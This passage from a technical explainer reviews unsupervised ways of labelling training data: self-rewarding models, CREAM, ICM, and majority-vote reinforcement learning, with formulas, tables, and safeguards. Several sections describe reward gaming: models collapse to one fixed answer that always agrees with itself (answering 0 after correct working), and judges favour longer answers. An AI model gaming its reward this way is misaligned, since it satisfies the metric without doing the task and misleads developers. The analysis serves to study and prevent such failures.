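Repeated verdicts tend to repeat the same mistakes, but a second signal may fail on different pairs. Self-rewarding language models provide one. In these systems, a single model writes several answers to a prompt, ranks them and trains on its own rankings by direct preference optimisation, then repeats the cycle. Training changes how probable the model finds each answer, and this change works as a score:

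$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a reference model, usually the one from before preference training. An answer that has become much more probable gets a high score. The model never has to state a verdict.

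*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares these scores across training rounds. For each prompt, the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. The system computes Kendall's τ between the two rankings and converts it to $(\tau+1)/2$, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order. If one model ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, a share of 0.83.

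The average of this figure over all prompts, $C$, sets how far to trust the labels. If $y^+$ is the current model's top answer and $y^-$ its bottom one, the training loss for the pair is

$$L = C\,\ell(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\ell(y^- \succ y^+),$$

where $\ell(a \succ b)$ is the ordinary loss when the label says that $a$ is better than $b$. This loss is lowest when the model prefers $y^+$ with probability $C$. With Llama 3, successive models agreed on 73% of answer pairs in one round and 92% in the next. At 73%, training aims for a moderate preference instead of near-certainty.

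Wang and colleagues motivate the method with pairs of equally good answers, from which the model should learn less. But because $C$ is an average, every pair in a round gets the same softening. If the two models agree on every pair for one prompt and on only half the pairs for another, both prompts get a $C$ of 0.75. The model then learns too little from the clear pairs and too much from the doubtful ones. A separate $C$ for each prompt would fit the motivation better, although an estimate from a handful of answers would be noisy.

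The formula also needs a lower limit on agreement. Without softening, successive Llama 3 models agreed on only 39% and 46% of pairs. Applying the formula at those rates would train the model to prefer the answers it had ranked last.

The next table shows the paper's average results on five question-answering benchmarks after two rounds of preference training. The external scorer was a separate reward model that also had access to the correct answers for the training questions.

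| Labels used in training | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| The model's own rankings | 80.7 | 40.1 |
| The model's own rankings, softened | 83.4 | 50.5 |
| External scorer | 82.1 | 59.3 |

With the weaker Llama 2, softening mainly prevented damage. The model's own rankings lowered its score by nine points, softened rankings raised it by one, and labels from an external scorer raised it by ten. With Llama 3, the softened rankings did slightly better than the external scorer. This suggests that the method depends on a model whose rankings are already fairly good. The benchmarks have correct answers, so they provide little evidence of how the method handles preferences.

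*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the likelihood-based score with the model's written verdicts. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two signals gave different rankings on 48–52% of answer pairs. This is about the rate expected by chance, which suggests that at least one of the signals was nearly useless there.

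The method makes the two signals comparable by turning each into a probability. For the written verdict, it uses the probability of the word that names the winner, averaged over two prompts and both answer orders. For the likelihood-based signal, it multiplies the difference between the two scores by 0.1 and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. If training has raised answer A's log-probability by 20 and answer B's by 5, the difference of 15 becomes 1.5, and A wins with probability 0.82.

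Preference training uses a pair only if both signals favour the same answer. A second training objective moves each signal towards the other whenever the other is at least 70% confident. The table shows what happens to four example pairs.

| Likelihood-based probability that A is better | Written verdict's probability | Preference training | Agreement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.60 | Treats A as better | Moves the written verdict towards 0.82 |
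| 0.82 | 0.35 | Skips the pair | Moves the written verdict towards 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | Skips the pair | Does nothing |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Skips the pair | Moves each signal towards the other |

The filter can help a good deal if the signals make different errors. If each is right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If their errors are always the same, they agree on every pair and accuracy stays at 70%. On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that labels on pairs where the signals matched were more accurate than either signal alone, so the errors were at least partly different. Training for agreement could reduce this benefit by passing one signal's errors to the other. In their experiment with instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, however, accuracy on matching pairs kept rising over three rounds.

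AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for answer length. On this benchmark, Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9% after three rounds. Ordinary self-rewarding with written verdicts left it at 10.7%, and labels from an external reward model brought it to 15.9%. The instruction-tuned version rose from 22.1% to 35.0%, compared with 24.0% under ordinary self-rewarding.

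Besides its use of agreement, the new method differs in averaging over several judging prompts and penalising long answers. Mistral-7B started the last round at 18.5% and reached 24.9%. When Zhou and colleagues repeated that round without selecting matching pairs, the model reached 22.4%, and without agreement training it reached 22.7%. Each component seems to add 2.2 to 2.5 points, and more than half of the round's gain remained when one of them was removed.

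### Searching for labels that fit together

The methods so far label each pair separately, while a different approach starts from the relations between labels. If one label marks honesty as less harmful than lying, another label in the same dataset should not mark it as more harmful, and labels for similar cases should follow the same standard.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the simplest relation of this kind, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, reads a model's internal activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. It looks for a direction in those activations that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ with a low value of

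$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rules out answering 0.5 to everything. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer. A similar probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the method using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. A developer without labels would need another way to choose.

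Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement, that the labels should predict one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D).$$

To compute the first term, the system measures the probability the model assigns to each item's label when shown all the other items with their current labels. The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The model $P_\theta$ has been pretrained to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

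The paper illustrates this with four claims about harm:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once for each claim in the pair.

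| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | $I(D)$ | $U$ with α = 1 | $U$ with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14 |

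With α at 1, the sensible labels in the first row score highest. The second row also has no contradictions, and scores lower only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty and correct code. The third row mixes two standards, so its labels predict one another badly.

When α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with, labelling everything true gets the best score, because identical labels are very easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. In their experiments, maximising the score alone also left many contradictions, so the algorithm repairs them directly by choosing the best consistent labels for each contradictory pair.

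Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if $U$ rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, especially early on, so that it can recover from a bad start. An item needs two to four steps on average.

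Wen and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a set of user requests with two answers each, and on two tasks that involve judging whether an answer is true or a solution is correct. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from several sources and measured accuracy on separate test items.

| Training labels | Alpaca (preferences) | TruthfulQA (truth) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or correct labels | 65.5 | 92.0 | 78.1 |
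| Majority vote of ten GPT-4o verdicts | 65.2 | 81.9 | 75.1 |
| ICM | 68.0 | 90.9 | 77.0 |

On Alpaca, ICM beat crowdsourced human labels by 2.5 points. Each training pair had only one human label, while the test labels came from a majority of four people, so the human training labels were probably noisier than a careful company would accept. With 933 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because both methods were scored on the same pairs. ICM probably did at least as well as single crowdsourced labels here, but it may not do as well as good expert labels.

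The middle row shows the simplest use of repeated verdicts. ICM did better on all three tasks, and by nine points on TruthfulQA, even though the votes came from GPT-4o, a commercial model with extensive training on human labels. GPT-4o probably gets some of these questions wrong every time.

In a larger experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues used a modified version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs according to which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest, then trained a reward model on those labels. It averaged 0.79 on RewardBench. A reward model trained on 512 human labels from Anthropic's production data scored about 6% worse, but one trained on 5,000 such labels scored better. The larger set of human labels helped most on two difficult test sets, where the model trained on it was 66% accurate and most of the others were close to chance.

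They then used the ICM reward model and the one trained on human labels to train two assistants by reinforcement learning, over 250,000 episodes each. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants' responses. On average the two scored equally well, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The safety scores come from one reward model, so they would not reveal any fault it shares with the ICM labels.

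### When coherent labels follow the wrong feature

Wen and colleagues discuss an objection to unsupervised methods that Farquhar and colleagues raised in 2023. Many features of a text can satisfy simple logical constraints, so a method that looks for consistent labels may find one of these features instead of the truth. The length rule is again an example for preference pairs, because anyone who infers it from a few labels can predict the rest.

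Wen and colleagues answer that mutual predictability solves this problem. It clearly helps, since ICM was far more accurate than contrast-consistent search on all three of their tasks. But it selects the standard that is easiest for the model to infer, which need not be the one the developer wants. In their own experiment, they built a dataset of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun.

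This is a fair result for an arbitrary preference, but real labelling rules can be arbitrary too. A company may want its assistant to recommend a lawyer in some legal cases and answer directly in others, or count an unauthorised protest as moderate harm. If its rules differ from what the model learned from ordinary text, ICM will tend to produce coherent labels that follow what the model learned. Writing the rule into the claim should help when the model understands it. Wen and colleagues suggest doing this with written principles, but add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets them as intended.

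*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements, where people's standards differ more. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with each of four models. They were less accurate on some parts of ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories. With Mistral-7B, the labels were 96% accurate on common-sense cases but 60% accurate on utilitarian ones.

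The utilitarian task is the most relevant here because the model judges which of two situations is more pleasant, the same form as a preference pair. In the other tasks, it judges a single statement. Llama 3.1 8B also reached only 60% on the utilitarian task, while the 70B version reached 82%, so a more capable model may overcome much of the difficulty.

Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model in two stages. First, they used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples and trained an initial reward model on them. That model then labelled the other 195,000 or so training examples, and they trained the final reward model on the full set of about 199,000. Its accuracy on new examples was between 71.3% and 75.4%, which they describe as close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. This is lower than the 81% for ICM's own labels, though the samples differ. The second stage adds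 more labels but no new information about what people think, so any systematic mistake in the first 4,000 labels can spread to the rest.

They then trained one assistant with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons. They don't say who or what judged those comparisons, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the judge was a reward model trained on ICM labels, for example, it would favour the assistant trained against such a model.

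A further test shows that a dataset's design can favour a method that rewards coherence. Alizadeh and colleagues asked whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 social groups, such as immigrants, atheists or tall people. ICM made errors on 4.1% of statements, compared with 9.9% for ordinary chat models. The correct label in this benchmark depends only on the right, so it is the same for every group. Labels that are the same for every group are also the easiest to predict from one another, so ICM's objective favours the correct answers here. It would still favour uniform labels on a dataset where the correct label depended on the group.

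The balance of labels matters for a similar reason. When a preference dataset contains each pair in both orders, exactly one of the two claims must be true, so the labels are balanced. Without that constraint, ICM's search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label for every item. Safety labels for single answers have no such constraint. If 2% of answers involve severe harm, labelling them all as harmless breaks no rule and makes each label easy to predict. For rare harms, a developer using ICM would do better to compare the harmfulness of two answers than to label each answer separately.

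### Deciding which labels to keep, soften or check

A developer who uses majority votes has to decide how large a majority is enough. In the earlier voting example, where something misleads the judge on 30% of the pairs, five votes on each of 10,000 pairs would give these results:

| Pairs kept | Number kept | Labels that are right | Right labels minus wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 71% | 4,230 |
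| At least four votes to one | 8,670 | 74% | 4,240 |
| Unanimous only | 5,120 | 81% | 3,150 |

Dropping the 3–2 pairs loses no useful information, because half of their labels are wrong. Dropping the 4–1 pairs as well makes the remaining labels more accurate but throws away many more right labels than wrong ones. Dropping only the 3–2 pairs is therefore the better choice here, unless verdicts are very cheap and the developer can easily generate more pairs.

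A strict threshold also doesn't remove the most dangerous errors. Requiring unanimity reduces the share of misleading pairs in the data from 30% to 19%, but it reduces the share of those pairs with correct labels from about 6% to about 0.1%. Nearly all the misleading pairs that remain therefore train the reward model to repeat the judge's mistake.

Instead of dropping doubtful pairs, the developer can soften their labels. If $s$ is the estimated probability that the label is right, and $P$ is the reward model's probability for the answer that won the vote, the loss becomes

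$$-s\log P - (1-s)\log(1-P).$$

This is the same idea as in CREAM, but with a separate value for each level of agreement. The share of votes is a poor choice for $s$ because it would give 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three kinds of vote in the example, while the true accuracies are 0.81, 0.65 and 0.50. The expert sample described earlier would supply the true values.

Softening the label of a 3–2 pair to $s = 0.5$ teaches the reward model that the two answers are equally good. That is right if the judge hesitated between two good answers, but wrong if one answer contains a mistake that the judge only sometimes noticed. Dropping the pair avoids this error, so it is safer for pairs near 50% unless experts have found that most of them really are close. For pairs in between, softening keeps some useful information.

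One experiment suggests that cleaner labels don't always produce a better reward model. When Liang and colleagues used the human labels to remove the wrong pseudo-labels from ConsistRM's training, the average score changed from 73.5 to 73.3. Only about 9.5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong late in training, so there was little to gain. Cleaning could matter much more when 29% of the labels are wrong, as in the voting example.

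Experts should spend most of their time on the pairs with split votes, where mistakes are most common. In the example, a company with 1,000 expert labels could use 800 on 3–2 pairs and 200 on a random sample of unanimous pairs. That would correct about 400 mistakes among the 3–2 pairs and find about 40 of the roughly 980 among the unanimous pairs.

Those 40 pairs are useful for more than correcting individual labels, because they can show what misleads the judge. If the judge chose the longer answer in 35 of them, the developer can next send experts the other unanimous pairs in which it did the same, or change the judging prompt and collect the votes again. Pairs that may involve severe harm should go to experts regardless of the vote.

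## Training a model against its own agreement

A developer can use agreement as the training reward. The model answers each question many times, each answer that matches the majority gets a point, and training makes such answers more likely. The updated model then supplies the next majority. This requires no expert labels, but it rewards the model in the same way for getting more questions right as for giving more uniform answers.

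*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows the second outcome. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its samples agreed on 0, so both answers earned the full reward.

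### One question whose correct answer starts at 40%

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in 40% of its samples. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what majority rewards do to such a question. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If each round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

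$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The effect on the correct answer depends on how the other 60% of samples are spread. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| Round | Correct answer, if three wrong answers have 20% each | Correct answer, if one wrong answer has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
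| 1 | 64% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% |

Real training moves only part of the way in each step, so the change is slower but goes in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that majority rewards push the model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A preference pair without ties has only one possible wrong verdict, so it always follows the pattern in the right-hand column.

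The table assumes enough samples for the more likely answer to win every vote. With nine samples, the correct answer in the right-hand column would win the first vote 27% of the time, so a few items would reach the opposite result by chance.

The penalty does not prevent this, because He and colleagues measure it relative to the latest model, which keeps changing. A strong penalty tied to the original model would hold the correct answer at 20% in the right-hand column, but with a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ the correct answer would fall to 0.003%.

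He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Two rounds of training on votes

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had early success with a short version of this loop. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem. In each training pair, the preferred solution has the most common final answer and the rejected solution has the least common. The method drops a problem if fewer than half of its solutions share the most common answer.

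Clearer votes count for more. If $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the votes for the two answers and $k$ is the number of solutions, the pair has a weight of

$$w = \frac{V^+ - V^-}{k}.$$

A 7–1 vote gets a weight of 0.75, while a 4–3–1 vote gets 0.375. The model trains on the weighted pairs with a form of direct preference optimisation. The trained model then votes on the next round's problems, some of which a language model wrote.

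The table shows how often a single answer from a Llama 3 8B model was right. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the model trained on the test puzzles without their solutions.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| External reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 | 11.3 |
| Votes, one round | 61.0 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Votes, two rounds | 63.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
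| Correct answers, two rounds | 64.3 | 20.3 | – |

Training on votes worked almost as well as training on correct answers on both mathematics benchmarks. Prasad and colleagues still used known answers to about 800 problems from each benchmark to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep.

The gains also seemed to be running out. After one round, the majority vote over eight answers was right on 71.5% of GSM8K problems and 25.7% of MATH problems. After two rounds, these figures were 71.1% and 24.6%. The accuracy of single answers was still getting closer to that of the vote, but the vote, which supplies the labels, had stopped improving, and a third round added little.

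### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the loop for much longer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and they rewarded each solution that matched the majority. They updated the model after every batch of 16 problems, so the labels changed as the model changed. They trained on three problem sets and tested on separate competition problems.

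At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. On two of the collections, MATH and older AIME competition problems, it reached roughly the same peak. On the harder DAPO collection of 17,398 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's eventual performance. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

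During the collapse, the reward suddenly rose and the model moved sharply away from its original version. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the task they set, because a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself.

He et al. tested whether better settings could keep the model from getting worse. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B, and tuned each one separately. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. One of the other rewards led to answers that were too short, and two led to repetitive text.

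Both groups also found conditions under which accuracy held up for as long as they trained:

| What differed | Accuracy held up | Accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems (He and colleagues) | 32 or 128 | 512 or more |
| Difficulty (Shafayat and colleagues) | Easiest third of DAPO | All of DAPO |
| Source of the majority labels (Shafayat and colleagues) | The original model, fixed | The current model |
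| Starting model (He and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, by step 200; Llama-3.1-8B, by step 40 |

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small problem sets are safer because the model soon agrees with itself on every problem. All its answers then get the same reward, so it has nothing more to learn. With a large set, the model keeps getting new problems, and giving them all the same answer becomes the easiest way to get more reward.

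He et al. trained a model on majority answers to 32 problems. Almost all of those answers were wrong, but the model still improved on other competition problems. Some of the benefit of this kind of training must therefore come from something other than correct labels.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% on five benchmarks before training and 55.9% after training on majority votes. Training with random rewards raised the average to 52.8%, as did rewarding the model for putting its answer in the right format. So nearly half of the gain from training on majority votes may have had nothing to do with the votes.

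*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is an open question when training without labels works, and lists contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems, as one possible source of gains other than agreement. The evidence for early gains is good, but it is much less clear how much of them comes from agreement.

### Rewarding agreement with other models

A model has less control over the reward if other models supply the votes. Giving more uniform answers doesn't make those models agree with one another, so it can only increase its reward by matching their votes.

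In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compares the two kinds of vote. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem that matched a target answer and trained the model on them. The target was the model's own majority answer, the majority answer of three other models, or the correct answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two Qwen2.5 models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

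| Target | 1.5B: MATH-500 | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: GPQA | 7B: MATH-500 | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Other models' majority | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| Correct answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

Training the small model on the other models' votes gave most of the improvement on MATH-500 that training on correct answers gave, while training it on its own votes gave little. With the larger model, this advantage disappeared. Its own votes did slightly better on MATH-500 and GPQA, although Liu writes that the other models' votes did at least as well on every benchmark. Liu suggests that a stronger model's own majority answers are already reliable enough to learn from.

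These differences are too small to settle the matter. Liu trained each model only once per target. The MATH-500 gains are all multiples of half a point, which is possible with 200 test problems but not with 500. If the test did use 200, training the larger model on its own votes came out ahead by one problem, and the small model's result depends on six. Training on correct answers also gave the larger model its smallest gain on GSM8K, the benchmark it was trained on, which suggests a lot of noise.

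The experiment had only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether votes from other models would prevent a collapse over hundreds of steps.

### Mistakes that several models share

A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Liu measured the correlation between errors on the same problem, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Using models from different developers therefore reduces the correlation but leaves most of it.

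Liu also gives a formula for how often all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer. If $a$ is their average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors and $s$ the chance that a wrong model picks the most common wrong answer, the rate is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k + j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

In mathematics $s$ can be low because there are many ways to be wrong. For a preference pair without ties, $s$ is 1, since all wrong verdicts are the same. Suppose four judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong together on 0.16% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.47 the formula gives 6.4%, and with 0.68 it gives 11.2%. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.47 would still all be wrong on 2.9% of pairs. (These correlations come from questions with known answers, so the true figures for preferences could be higher or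 lower.)

In Liu's tests, four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 4.0% of olympiad problems and 3.0% of GPQA questions. The rate was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where models can more easily pick the same wrong answer. When all four gave the same answer on MMLU-Pro, they were right only 70% of the time.

Two of the six shared GPQA errors were grading mistakes. The others came from assumptions that all four models made. For example, they all calculated 2,500 revolutions for a particle in an accelerator, where the answer key gives 3,536. Because the panel was unanimous, training on its vote would treat this wrong answer as a label with full confidence.

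The four safety judges described earlier also shared many of their errors. Judging safety is closer to preference labelling than mathematics is, so this result suggests that shared errors matter at least as much in preference labelling as in mathematics.

### What carries over to preferences between free-form answers

Most of these experiments use mathematics because a program can tell whether two final answers match. But two good replies to a question about contesting a parking fine may not share a sentence. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that majority voting cannot be applied to long free-form answers, and He and colleagues say that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting. A developer can get around this by asking an AI judge which of two replies is better and counting its verdicts.

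The same feedback mathematics applies if the judge trains on its own majority verdicts. In the earlier voting example, where something misleads the judge on 30% of pairs, a single verdict is right 69% of the time, and two verdicts on the same pair agree 78% of the time. If training pushes the judge to give the initial majority verdict on every pair, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy rises only to 70%. The developer also loses the split votes, which were the only sign of which pairs an expert should check.

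A judge can also agree with itself perfectly by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, just as a model can by answering 0 to every science question.

The early gains may be smaller for preferences, because wrong verdicts can't be spread across many possibilities as wrong answers can in mathematics. Part of the gain also comes from learning the expected format, which helps little if a judge already gives clear verdicts. The improvement from training on wrong majority answers and the figures of 1,000 steps and 128 problems may also be specific to mathematics, since these studies didn't test them on preferences.

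In the one relevant result from a preference judge, Liang and colleagues' ConsistRM method did worse without its older, fixed labels. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that fixed labels are more stable, but it is a single experiment.

A developer may instead keep the judge fixed and use its verdicts to train a separate model that writes answers. That model can't change how the judge votes, so this feedback disappears. But the model can still learn to produce whatever the judge consistently favours, such as apologies.

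### Warning signs

Falling diversity is a useful warning when answers to different questions become alike. Samples for the same question are expected to converge, because the training rewards agreement. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments on small test sets, the model's samples for nearly every problem ended up agreeing on one answer, and the model stayed accurate. To detect the harmful kind of convergence in mathematics, a developer can track how often the most common final answer appears across the whole dataset. The equivalent for a judge is how often it picks the first answer or the longer one.

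The randomness of the text is a less reliable sign of collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding majority answers reduced randomness faster than rewarding correct answers did. But Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote highly random text before its fixed answer, so a developer who watched only for repetitive text could have missed the collapse.

A sudden jump in agreement, together with a sharp move away from the original model, is another reason to stop and look at some outputs. Both can be measured without labels. But a slower decline may not produce a jump. The judge in the voting example would show steadily rising agreement with almost no change in accuracy, and detecting that takes expert labels.

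In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating the feedback's quality separately from the model's ability. Here that means checking both the majority labels and single verdicts against the expert sample. If single verdicts are improving but the majority labels are not, as in Prasad and colleagues' second round, the model can gain little from further training.

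### Safeguards and a stopping rule

The simplest safeguard is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep the resulting labels fixed. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this gave about the same accuracy as updating the labels continuously and was much more stable. The labels still contain the original model's mistakes, but mistakes made later in training can't add to them.

A compromise is to let the labelling model follow the trained one slowly. After each step, the developer updates its parameters $\bar\theta$ from those of the trained model, $\theta$, by

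$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta.$$

The parameters from before training still make up half of the labelling model after 69 steps with $m = 0.99$, and after 693 steps with $m = 0.999$. A larger $m$ gives the developer more time to notice a problem, but if training continues for long enough, the labeller will come to make the same mistakes as the model.

Discarding items with low agreement also helps, up to a point. Prasad and colleagues varied the share of votes that an answer needed on MATH:

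| Minimum share of votes | Training pairs | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 14.8% |

The strictest threshold gave the most accurate labels but left too few of them. In the second round, Prasad and colleagues raised the minimum agreement from 50% to 60% on MATH and to 70% on GSM8K, because the trained model agreed with itself more often. Keeping the old threshold would let in more doubtful items each round.

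Training on very few items also avoided collapse, but this is less useful for preferences. At the pace of Feng and colleagues' students, one person could label 128 pairs in about 22 hours, so a developer might as well use expert labels.

Where some expert labels exist, training on both the labels and votes is probably better than training on either alone. On GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues reached 66.6% by combining correct answers with votes on new problems, compared with 64.3% for correct answers alone and 63.9% for votes alone.

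Finally, the developer needs a rule for when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time. For a preference judge, the developer can keep a random sample of expert-labelled pairs out of training and use it the same way. The next table shows an invented run with 250 such pairs.

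| Step | Agreement after an order swap | Longer answer chosen | Expert labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 55% | 185 |
| 100 | 84% | 56% | 196 |
| 200 | 89% | 58% | 199 |
| 300 | 94% | 66% | 197 |
| 400 | 98% | 79% | 184 |

A reasonable rule is to stop after two consecutive checks without a new best score and keep the best version. Here the developer would stop at step 400 and go back to step 200. The small drop at step 300 could be chance, but agreement had risen by five points without a gain in accuracy, and the judge was choosing longer answers more often. The drop from 199 to 184 is less likely to be chance. If 25 verdicts went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the net loss of 15 is about two and a half times its standard error of $\sqrt{35} \approx 5.9$.

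The developer should set this rule before training starts, since rising agreement makes it tempting to keep training. The score of 199 is probably slightly too high because the developer chose that version for its high score. A new set of expert labels would give a fairer estimate of the final judge's accuracy.
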